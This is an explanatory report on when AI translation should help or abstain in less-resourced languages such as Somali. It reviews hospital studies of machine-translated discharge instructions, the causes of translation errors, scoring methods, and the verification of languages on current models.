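# When AI should help and when it should abstain in less-resourced languages

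## The choice between imperfect help and no help

AI systems translate text and answer questions less reliably in languages with little digital text to learn from. Someone therefore has to decide when a system should help in these languages anyway and when it should abstain, meaning decline to translate or answer. The decision matters most for medical and emergency instructions, because a wrong word or a lack of instructions can injure someone.

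Suppose a parent who reads only Somali is taking a child home from hospital. A nurse hands over a page in English that explains how much medicine to give, how to look after the wound, and which signs mean the child should come straight back. An AI tool on the nurse's computer could translate the page into Somali in seconds, but parts of the translation would be wrong.

Some American hospitals routinely face a choice between imperfect translation and none. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) lists Somali among the top four languages other than English at Seattle Children's Hospital. It reports that professional translation of written material usually takes several days, and 90 to 120 minutes at best. The study also tested an AI translator on real discharge pages, and its Somali translations were far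 worse than the professionals'.

The hospital has roughly four options. It can serve, which means printing the AI's Somali translation and handing it over. It can serve with safeguards, by having a Somali speaker check the page first, restricting the tool to sentences that someone has translated in advance, or attaching a warning and the English original. It can give the job to a person. Jue (2026), an emergency physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, recommends that staff either go through the page with a qualified interpreter by phone or video while the patient is present, or send it to a professional translation team. Finally, the hospital can refuse, and the parent goes home with the English page.

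When a human interpreter is available, the AI should clearly hand over to them. Federally funded hospitals in the US have a legal duty to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care, but they may still be unable to reach a Somali interpreter at two in the morning. Refusing to provide an AI translation looks safe to the hospital because it avoids issuing a bad one. But the parent still has a child to look after, and may end up with the same error after running the page through a free app at home, asking an older child to read it, or guessing.

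Degraded help is help that is measurably less accurate, complete or clear than the same system gives in English. Comparing it with English is useful for describing the system, but the choice to offer it should depend on what the person would get otherwise. For a parent who needs medical instructions in Somali, the alternative to a flawed translation could be an interpreter in ten minutes or nothing at all. A translation that would be reckless to use when an interpreter is on the way can be worth having when there is no other help. The content also matters, since a clumsy sentence about keeping a bandage dry does less damage than a wrong dose.

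About 26 million people in the US have a limited ability to understand English, known in law and the census as limited English proficiency. The figure comes from *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, and is based on census data. It includes speakers of Spanish and other languages with plenty of digital text, so the group facing the Somali parent's problem is smaller. Worldwide, that group is far larger, as the usual way of sorting languages shows.

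### What makes a language less-resourced

A less-resourced language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. AI models learn a language from digital text. A labelled dataset is a set of examples to which people have attached the right answer, such as English sentences paired with good Somali translations. Developers use these datasets to teach a system a task and to test whether it has learned it.

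Researchers most often sort languages with the six-class scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The scale uses the number of Wikipedia pages in a language to estimate how much raw text exists, and the number of datasets in the large catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association to estimate how much labelled data exists. Each dataset counts once, regardless of its size.

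| Class | Name | Examples | What exists | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | Virtually no digital text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Cherokee | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion |
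| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Classes 0 and 1, the bottom two, have about two billion speakers between them. Fewer people than that depend on AI working in these languages, because many also speak a better-resourced one, but speakers of less-resourced languages are still not a tiny group.

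*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, by Joshi and colleagues, makes the same point by comparing Dutch and Somali. It lists Dutch with 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, and Somali with 18 million speakers, 5,500 articles and 2 datasets. More recent counts put both languages at around 25 million native speakers, yet in December 2026 the Dutch Wikipedia had about 2.2 million articles, more than 150 times the Somali Wikipedia's total of about 14,200.

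The wider web is just as uneven. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Somali for websites* reports that less than 0.1% of sites whose language the firm could identify use Somali. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts the share for English at 49.5% in August 2026.

Wealth partly explains why some languages have more data than others. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) found a moderate correlation (0.56) between the number of Wikipedia articles in a language and the share of GDP that could be attributed to its speakers. It also showed that a language's class depends on which data sources are counted. Adding the datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository, changed the class of 87 languages and raised 84 of them. Welsh went from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. Under the original count, class 1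 included both Gujarati, which had 56 million native speakers and was supported by Google Translate, and Gorontalo, which had 1 million speakers and was not. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for measuring a language's raw text by how much of it is in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, instead of Wikipedia.

A language's class is a decent first guess at how much trouble to expect, but it cannot show how well a given model handles the language, partly because AI companies train on text that none of these catalogues list.

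### How scarce text turns into errors

A language model learns by predicting text one piece, or token, at a time. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which a program called a tokenizer builds from the most frequent letter sequences in its training text. Common English words usually get a token each. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) explains that a tokenizer trained mostly on high-resource languages splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. A Somali word may be split into three or four fragments that mean nothing on their own. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), this fragmentation dilutes meaning and weakens the statistical signal the model learns from. The model therefore learns less from each of the few examples it has of the language.

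The simplest error is giving a word the wrong meaning. On a hospital page, "discharge" can mean going home or fluid coming out of a wound. A model trained on thousands of translated medical pages in Spanish has a good basis for choosing, because those pages include both senses in context. If its training data includes only a handful of such pages in Somali, it may use the more common sense or a loosely related word, and the sentence can still read smoothly.

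A model can invent words when it builds them from several tokens. If a word is a single token, a wrong choice gives another real word. A word split into four tokens requires four correct choices in a row, and a wrong one can join plausible fragments into something no Somali speaker has ever said. If each choice were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole word would be right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). These numbers are only illustrative, but the risk of inventing a word generally rises with the number of tokens.

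A model can also drift into another language partway through a response. It chooses each token from candidates in all the languages it was trained on, so when it has too little evidence for a Somali continuation, it can produce an English one. More English then becomes more likely, because English words in the training text mostly follow other English words. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes a related pattern in text that already mixes languages, where models often default to the dominant one.

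It is less clear how much the tokenizer contributes to these failures. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) proposes the token activation rate as a measure of how well a model's vocabulary represents a language, and suggests poor representation as a possible reason translations fail. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) says that inefficient tokenization "may be a key factor". This caution is sensible because the languages whose words are split into many tokens are mostly the ones with little text, which makes the two causes hard to separate. A better tokenizer also would not supply the missing medical pages.

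The shortage of data in a language also makes the resulting errors harder to detect. Developers have few labelled datasets to test against, and a developer who cannot read Somali will not notice when a model outputs a word that does not exist.

### Translating a page and answering a question

Two kinds of system can do the nurse's job. A dedicated translation system, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, only turns text in one language into text in another. It learns mainly from sentences people have already translated, and Joshi and colleagues say it needs millions of examples. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from all kinds of text and can translate, summarize, explain or hold a conversation. The Seattle hospital compared one of each and chose the dedicated system, because its language staff preferred that system's output in a small trial and its informatics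 leaders worried that a large language model would hallucinate, or produce content with no basis in the source. The hospital was comparing products from a few years ago.

A dedicated system comes with a menu of languages, and if Somali is missing, the nurse cannot select it. A large language model has no such menu, so anyone can type a request in almost any language and usually get a response, whether or not anyone has tested the model in that language.

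The task matters at least as much as the system. When an AI translates a discharge page, a clinician has already decided what the page should say. The AI can only introduce translation errors, and a bilingual reader can find them by comparing the two versions. If a parent types "my daughter's wound smells, what should I do?" in Somali, the AI has to understand the question, get the medical advice right and write the answer in good Somali. It can fail at any of these, and there is no source text to compare the answer with. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark that 23 physicians and medical experts helped to build in nine languages, accounts for these different failures when scoring open-ended answers. It rates the medical content for qualities such as safety and completeness, and separately flags bad terminology, poor fluency and replies in the wrong language.

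### Abstaining by language and by request

An AI provider can abstain for a whole language, deciding before any request arrives based on how well the system performs in that language overall. According to GAO, the US National Weather Service uses AI to translate some forecasts and warnings into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. Somali readers get nothing from that project. Leaving out a language, for whatever reason, has the same effect on its readers as refusing their requests, but no one sees a refusal.

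A system that generally serves Somali can also abstain on a single request, such as a particular page or one sentence about dosage. *HealMed* counts a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information, so a heavily hedged reply that still tells the user something does not count.

Suppose a system would get 70 of every 100 Somali pages right. Abstaining for the whole language prevents the 30 bad pages but also loses the 70 good ones. Deciding request by request could keep most of the 70, but only if something can tell good pages from bad when the nurse makes the request. Otherwise the refusals would be effectively random, and the hospital would again have to decide for the language as a whole. A language-wide rule also lets staff book interpreters in advance, whereas a refusal at the bedside leaves them little time to find one.

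Either way, somebody needs to know how well the system works in Somali, and a product page that lists Somali as "supported" does not show this. A more useful label is "verified language", meaning a language in which a named version of a system has passed a stated test for a stated task. The label applies only to that combination of version, language and task.

The choice has to take the version into account because one product name can cover several systems. The Seattle hospital gave its AI translator extra professionally translated documents in Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese, then kept the enriched version for Vietnamese only and used the basic one for the rest. The vendor had not enabled extra training for Somali, so Vietnamese and Somali families got different versions of the same translator.

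The language should be stated precisely. Somali has several dialects, and a test in the northern one is weak evidence about Maay, which people speak in the south. Direction also matters, because translating English into Somali is different from translating Somali into English. The task matters too. Passing a test on discharge pages does not verify a system for flood warnings, and it is very little evidence that the system can answer the parent's question about the wound.

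Verification means that a system met a pass mark on a known test, and people have to set that mark with the possible harm in mind. A verified system can still make errors on the next page. Verification can also lapse without anyone at the hospital doing anything. When a vendor replaces the model behind an online service, the nurse sees the same button as the day before, but the test result applies only to the old model.

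## Measuring errors in translated medical instructions

Before a hospital can call Somali a verified language for discharge pages, someone has to score the system's Somali translations. Researchers mostly have bilingual people judge how far each translated medical instruction departs from the English and whether the difference could hurt a patient. Across their studies, AI has translated far worse than professionals into Somali and Armenian, and about as well as professionals into Spanish. Results vary for languages in between, such as Chinese and Vietnamese, partly because the researchers ran their tests so differently.

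### How people score a translation

Most of these studies rate translations on four scales from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Fluency measures grammar and readability. Adequacy measures how much of the original information the translation keeps, and meaning measures whether it keeps the sense and intent. Severity measures how the errors could affect the patient. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information* (Elliott, Guitard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI translation for patients and found that many took these scales from the same 2011 paper.

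A translation can do well on one scale and terribly on another. If it tells a parent to give two tablets instead of one, it is perfectly fluent and keeps nearly all the information, but it could poison the child. Severity is therefore the scale that matters most to the nurse with the Somali page. These examples come from the scoring guide that Martos and colleagues used at Seattle Children's Hospital:

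| Score | Effect on the patient | English original | Error in the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | Check that the nasogastric (feeding) tube is in the right place | "Test tube" instead of "nasogastric tube" |
| 2 | Impairs care | Expect changes in sensation after surgery | "Changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist if the child is limping | An unintelligible word instead of "limping" |
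| 4 | Unclear effect | Call the doctor about lethargy | "Excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | Call the orthopedic resident on-call | "On-call" left out |

Scores of 1, 2 and 3 count as clinically impactful errors.

Good studies blind their raters to whether a person or a machine produced the text, because a rater who distrusts AI might otherwise mark down the machine's text. Blinding is imperfect because odd phrasing can reveal that a machine produced the text.

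Raters should also score a professional translation of the same text, since professionals make mistakes too. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016) had people rate only six sentences, and one of the professional's Spanish sentences contained an error that could have affected patients. Without a professional version for comparison, a high error rate could be due to either a bad translator or a strict rater.

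Some researchers also set a noninferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall they will accept. Let *d* be the professionals' mean score minus the AI's mean score. The AI is noninferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for *d*, roughly the range of values that fit the data, lies below the margin. Martos and colleagues set their margin at 0.2 points after consulting the hospital's language staff. For severity in Spanish, *d* was 0.03 and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.14, so the AI passed. For meaning in Spanish, *d* was 0.08, but the interval reached 0.20, so the AI failed. A system can fail this test without being demonstrably worse than the professionals, because it fails whenever the data don't rule out a shortfall as large as the margin.

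A set of translations can pass on its mean score and still include a section that could harm a child. If one section out of 148 scores 1 instead of 5, the mean falls by only 0.03. The share of sections with a clinically impactful error is therefore more informative for a hospital than the mean.

### The Seattle Children's study

Martos and colleagues used 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had issued to families between May 2023 and May 2024. The sets ran from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243, and 27 were template text rather than text a clinician had written for one patient. A professional vendor and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every set into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The researchers then divided the sets into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

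Two professional translators per language scored the translations, and neither had worked on them. They practiced together on six sets and then each scored about half of the sections. The same person always scored both the AI and the professional version of a set, so a rater's harshness applied to both. When raters could not tell whether an error mattered clinically, two pediatricians decided.

| Language | AI sections with a clinically impactful error | Professional sections with one | Mean severity score, AI | Mean severity score, professional |
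|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 4.66 | 4.69 |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 3.59 | 4.42 |
| Simplified Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 3.45 | 4.35 |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 2.43 | 4.47 |

Only 12 of the 148 sections the AI translated into Somali were free of clinically impactful errors. The average severity score was 2.43, between "impairs care" and "delays care". The fluency score was lower, at 2.08, so many of the sentences would have been hard to read.

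In Spanish, the AI was noninferior on adequacy and severity, narrowly missed noninferiority on meaning, and was clearly worse on fluency. In the other three languages, it did not show noninferiority on any of the four scales.

Microsoft did not offer extra training for Somali, but this probably explains little of the gap. The hospital supplied 1,917 professionally translated documents in Spanish and 216 in Chinese for the extra training, and its staff saw no improvement. Even with extra training, 41% of the Vietnamese sections had a clinically impactful error. But the hospital compared the trained and untrained versions on only two sets of instructions per language, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

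Scarce text cannot fully explain the errors either. Chinese has an enormous amount of digital text, yet the AI made clinically impactful errors in half of the Chinese sections. Martos and colleagues note that machines translate less well between languages with very different sentence structures, such as English and Chinese. They also caution against comparing languages too closely, because each language had its own raters. The Chinese raters found clinically impactful errors in 20% of the professionally translated sections, more than the raters in any other language, so they may have been stricter.

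Comparing the AI with professionals in the same language removes most of that problem. The gap was zero in Spanish, 27 percentage points in Vietnamese, 32 in Chinese and 79 in Somali. The 148 sections came from only 34 sets, and sections from the same set tend to resemble each other, so the published intervals understate the uncertainty. Even so, the 79-point gap in Somali is far too large to be due to chance.

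### Somali, Armenian and other languages with less text

A large language model also translated poorly into Somali. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o translate 20 real instructions from a children's hospital into six languages on December 1, 2024. Forty-two professional linguists, clinicians and family caregivers scored the output blind alongside professional translations.

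ChatGPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. In Bengali, which the researchers also class as a language with little digital text, ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. A hospital that refused to use AI for every language in that class would have rejected Bengali translations that raters scored about as highly as professional ones.

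Jue describes a small test at Harborview Medical Center in which hospital translators took phrases that ChatGPT or Google Translate had translated from English and translated them back without seeing the originals. They found nonsensical phrases and invented words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. Jue gives no error rates or model versions, so the test shows that these failures happen but not how often.

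Spoken translation adds a source of error, because a system has to recognize the words before it can translate them. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested the app's voice mode in early 2026. A researcher read 14 passages of real doctors' speech into a phone, including "ah" and "um", and the app translated them into six languages. Qualified interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Other translators then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician judged whether the errors mattered without knowing which version was which.

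The clinician found clinically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's passages and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14% in both Spanish and Vietnamese, 29% in Amharic, 36% in Arabic, 50% in Swahili and 57% in Burmese. In one passage, an instruction to do something "every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning."

These rates are rough. The Burmese figure, 8 of 14 passages, is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 82%. The Burmese counts also appear inconsistent, with 8 clinically wrong passages but only 4 linguistically wrong ones, even though the clinician was supposed to review only passages that researchers had already marked as partly or totally wrong. The linguistic count may include only the totally wrong passages. Even so, the app did significantly worse in the four less common languages together (43%)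 than in Spanish and Vietnamese (14%).

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Google Translate and Copilot produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions, one of the four Portuguese ones and none of the Vietnamese ones. ChatGPT-4 produced no potentially harmful text in any of the three languages.

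The absence of harmful errors in 12 translations is limited evidence that the tool is safe. A tool that made a harmful error in 22% of translations would still have about a 5% chance of producing 12 without any. The doctors also wrote the four instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, specifically for the study. One professional translator per language scored the translations, with no human translation for comparison.

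In the broadest and most favorable study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) tested 26 languages and found an overall success rate of 95%. They wrote instructions for three imaginary emergency visits and asked people who described themselves as fluent to answer yes-or-no questions about the translations. Five languages scored below 90%: Amharic, Oromo, Yoruba, French and Portuguese. French and Portuguese have far more digital text than the other three, and other studies rate machine translation into Portuguese highly, so the low scores for French and Portuguese may reflect the reviewers as much as the translations.

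### Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Russian

In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on 50 sets of real emergency department instructions (316 sentences). Professional translators translated the output back into English, and physicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and whether any error could cause significant harm.

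ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each got about 90% or more of the sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, according to *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026). No more than 1% of sentences in any of the three languages had potentially harmful errors.

Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the Russian results to complicated sentences in the instructions rather than to how common the language is. But the tools did better when translating the same sentences into Spanish and Chinese, so complexity can help explain the Russian results only if it causes more trouble in Russian than in the other two languages.

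*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), presented at an emergency medicine conference in May, was more favorable still to machine translation. It covers 53 real instructions, with the clinicians' spelling and grammar mistakes left in, translated into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese by Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and human professionals. Blinded professional interpreters scored the translations. Both tools were noninferior on adequacy, meaning and severity in all three languages, but fell short on fluency in Spanish and Portuguese. Clinically significant errors were not significantly more frequent in the machine translations, and the interpreters often mistook machine translations for professional ones.

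The human translations in that comparison came from medical interpreters, who mainly work with speech. Wu and colleagues stress that medical translators, who work with written text, have different training. The human translations may therefore have been a weaker benchmark than those in Seattle.

The best scores come from a test in Spanish alone. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 real instructions after refining their prompt on smaller batches. Physicians and interpreters gave the translations an average severity score of 5.0. A reviewer flagged only one translation, over the Spanish term for "concussion", which the team later decided was acceptable. There was no human translation for comparison, but with scores this high a professional could hardly have done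 better.

### Earlier tests

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) already found a difference between languages. Google Translate translated 92% of sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could cause significant harm. In one case, a doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it for now, but Google Translate rendered this in Chinese as an instruction to keep taking it.

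In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to check translations of 20 common phrases into seven languages. Google Translate kept the meaning of 94% of the phrases in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian, where it translated "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile".

Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) reports potentially clinically significant errors in 33.3% of ChatGPT-4's Haitian Creole translations, 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of the professionals'. Both tools did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese.

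The table puts the main results side by side. Figures in brackets are for professional translators or interpreters in the same study.

| Study | Language | System | Date of system tested | Who rated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martos and colleagues | Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese, Somali | Azure AI Translator | Not stated; instructions from 2023–24 | Professional translators | Clinically impactful errors in 7%, 41%, 52% and 92% of sections (7%, 14%, 20%, 13%) |
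| Brewster and colleagues | Armenian, Bengali and four others | ChatGPT-4o | December 2024 | Linguists, clinicians, caregivers | Quality scores only: Armenian 2.4 (3.6), Bengali 3.6 (3.5) |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Spanish, Vietnamese, Amharic, Arabic, Swahili, Burmese | Google Translate, voice mode | Early 2026 | A clinician, from back-translations | Clinically wrong passages: 14%, 14%, 29%, 36%, 50%, 57% (4.8% overall) |
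| Wu and colleagues | Albanian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | September 2024 | One professional translator per language | Harmful text in 0 of 12 translations for ChatGPT-4; for the other two, in 2, 1 and 0 of 4 instructions |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2025) | 26 languages | Google Translate | Not stated; published December 2025 | People who called themselves fluent | 5% overall; above 10% in five languages |
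| Kong and colleagues | Spanish, Chinese, Russian | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Not stated; published 2025 | Physicians, from back-translations | Potentially harmful errors in at most 1% of sentences |
| *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese | ChatGPT-4o, Google Translate | Not stated; presented May 2026 | Professional interpreters | No significant difference from professionals |
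| Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2026) | Spanish | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not stated; instructions from late 2024 | Physicians and interpreters | 1 of 100 flagged, then cleared |
| Healio | Haitian Creole | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | Not stated; published 2024 | Clinicians | 33.3% and 23.3% (8.3%) |
| Taira and colleagues | Spanish, Armenian and five others | Google Translate | 2019–20 | Volunteer native speakers | Meaning lost in 6% of Spanish and 45% of Armenian phrases |
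| Khoong and colleagues | Spanish, Chinese | Google Translate | Not stated; published 2019 | Clinicians, from back-translations | Potentially harmful errors in 2% and 8% of sentences |

### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ most clearly for Chinese. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 52% of the sections the AI translated, while Kong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in no more than 1% of sentences.

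Some of that difference comes from the unit that researchers counted, because a section has more chances to contain an error than a sentence, and a page has more than a section. In Kong's Russian results, ChatGPT-4 got about 11% of sentences wrong, and a set of instructions averaged about 6.3 sentences. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, 52% of the sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.89^6.3). Elliott and colleagues report that 56% actually did.

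Counting errors by section rather than by sentence cannot explain most of the gap in Chinese, though. A Seattle section of 30 to 80 words probably contains two to five sentences. If 1% of sentences had a harmful error, at most about 5% of sections would have one, far below 52%.

What the raters read and what they counted as harm probably explain more of the difference. In Seattle, professional translators read the Chinese and counted anything that might delay care. Kong's physicians read back-translations, which are English versions another translator made from the Chinese, and counted only significant or life-threatening harm. A back-translator who works out what a garbled sentence must mean may write it in clear English, and then the physician never sees the problem. Khoong and colleagues had a second translator check the back-translations that looked wrong. This catches errors the back-translator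 added, but it misses garbled sentences the back-translator made clear, because those don't look wrong.

The Seattle raters found clinically impactful errors in 20% of the professional Chinese sections, which also suggests that they scored strictly. Kong and colleagues did not include professional translations, so we don't know how their physicians would have judged them. Comparing the gap between AI and professional error rates across studies is safer than comparing the raw rates.

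The conference comparison included professional translations, and machine translations matched them in Chinese. Its margin was 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 in Seattle, but applying the wider margin to the Seattle results would change only one of 16 verdicts. Spanish would pass on meaning, while Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali would still fail on every scale. The remaining explanations for the different results in Chinese are the systems, the texts, the raters and the quality of the human translations, all of which differ between the two studies.

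Brewster and colleagues generally found ChatGPT-4o worse than professional translators in Chinese, while the conference comparison found it noninferior. Both findings can be true because Brewster's team looked for any difference, and the conference researchers tested whether the difference was larger than half a point.

Measured error rates depend on the text tested, and real instructions are messier than standardized ones. Khoong and colleagues found that the odds of a wrong translation were 2.6 times as high when a sentence had a spelling or grammar mistake. One clinician had mistyped "low back strain" as "low back stain", and Google Translate rendered it as a mark on the patient's back. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* (Khoong, 2024), a later test of Chinese translations, linked Google's errors both to grammar mistakes and to the sentences that tell patients when to come back, which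 are among the most important instructions. Studies that use clean text, such as those by Wu and colleagues and by Carreras Tartak and colleagues in 26 languages, probably make the tools look more accurate than they would be on a ward. Error rates can still be high with standardized text in languages the tools handle poorly, as they were for the Haitian Creole translations.

It is less clear how much professional and volunteer raters differ. Taira's volunteers judged 94% of the Spanish phrases and 82% of the Chinese ones accurate, close to the 92% and 81% that Khoong's clinicians found using professional back-translations. Taira and colleagues take this as a sign that community members and professionals judge translations similarly. But the volunteers rated short stock phrases and the clinicians rated real instructions, so easier text could have hidden a difference between the raters.

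Raters also disagree with each other. Brewster and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and found that it ranged from 0.50 in Arabic to 0.77 in Armenian, with Somali at 0.61. This is a good reason to distrust results that rely on one rater per language.

Another limitation is that almost all the raters know English, so they can often guess the English phrase behind a clumsy translation in a way that a parent who reads only Somali cannot. Elliott and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies in their review had involved patients, and only one had involved members of the public. The published scores may therefore overstate how much the people who need the translations would understand.

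These differences in method cannot explain the Somali result, because the same raters, using the same scale on the same text, found clinically impactful errors in 92% of the sections translated by AI and 13% of those translated by professionals. Different researchers using a different system then found Somali among the two worst of six languages. Armenian translations were also poor twice, with Google Translate in 2019–20 and with ChatGPT-4o in late 2024.

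The age of the system is the hardest factor to deal with, because even a good study can be out of date by the time it is published. Google Translate has clearly improved since the 2019 study. Kong's team, which included some of the same researchers, found it significantly more accurate in Spanish and Chinese, and potentially harmful errors in Chinese fell from 8% of sentences to no more than 1%. Bengali translation may have improved even more. Elliott and colleagues describe a 2019 test in which Google Translate's Bengali scored below 2 out of 5. In late 2024, ChatGPT-4o's Bengali matched that of professionals, although the two tests used different texts and scales.

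Human rating is too slow to keep up with such changes. Wu and colleagues tested tools from September 2024 and published in April 2026, 19 months later. The newest large language models named in these studies are ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. A hospital choosing a newer model in December 2026 will find no human ratings of it here and will have to rely mainly on automatic scoring.

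## Verifying a language on current models

The best models of 2026 understand less-resourced languages far better than the 2024 models that people rated in hospital studies. On multiple-choice tests, some now score almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. But to translate a discharge page into Somali, a model has to write the language correctly, and the main medical tests published in 2026 did not include it. So a hospital that wants to use a current model still has to verify the language itself.

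Human raters still score machine translation below human translation in at least one language with little text. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), experts rated 100 medical documents that people and a large language model had each translated into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. The human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and the model's averaged 4.18. The gap in fluency was wider, at 4.33 against 3.86. The researchers call machine translation promising for building medical datasets in Tetun. A dataset can still be useful with a few bad pages, but a parent who relies on one of those pages could be harmed.

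### Translating into a language and back

Bilingual raters are hardest to recruit for the languages that most need testing. Back-translation doesn't require them, because anyone who reads English can compare the original text with the version translated back into English. A machine can do both the return translation and the comparison, which makes it practical to repeat the test for every new model.

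*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on recent models. The test used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 in the versions available in late 2025. Each model translated 22 English documents into eight languages, then translated its own output back in a separate request so that it could not see the original. Half of the documents were vaccine information sheets from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and half were American Cancer Society guides for patients. Of the 704 round trips, 702 were completed. Content filters blocked the other two, both by Kimi K2.

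The main score came from LaBSE, a model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers. According to Google's *Language-Agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), it covers 109 languages and was trained partly on 17 billion sentences. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. If *u* and *v* are the lists for the original and the back-translation, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). Identical texts score 1. Anyaegbuna and colleagues treat a score above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning, and a difference of 0.05 as meaningful.

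All four models averaged more than 0.92. Tagalog scored 0.950 and Haitian Creole 0.955, about the same as Spanish at 0.954. The researchers also had the models back-translate each other's output, measured how closely the models' translations agreed, and compared them with professional translations using COMET, a second automatic score.

| What the score compares | Tagalog and Haitian Creole | Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese | p-value |
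|---|---|---|---|
| The original and the same model's back-translation (LaBSE) | 0.952 | 0.948 | 0.066 |
| The original and another model's back-translation (LaBSE) | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.084 |
| Different models' translations of one document (LaBSE) | 0.937 | 0.945 | below 0.001 |
| The model's translation and a professional's (COMET) | 0.837 | 0.879 | below 0.001 |

The two middle p-values also take in Korean and Arabic, which the researchers class as medium-resource.

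### Why a high score does not verify a language

A p-value of 0.066 means that if the two groups of languages were the same, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 6.6% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%. Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that they failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference. To show that translations into Tagalog are about as good as those into Spanish, they would have had to set a margin in advance and run a noninferiority test, as the Seattle researchers did. Later in the paper they nevertheless describe performance in Haitian Creole as "equivalent".

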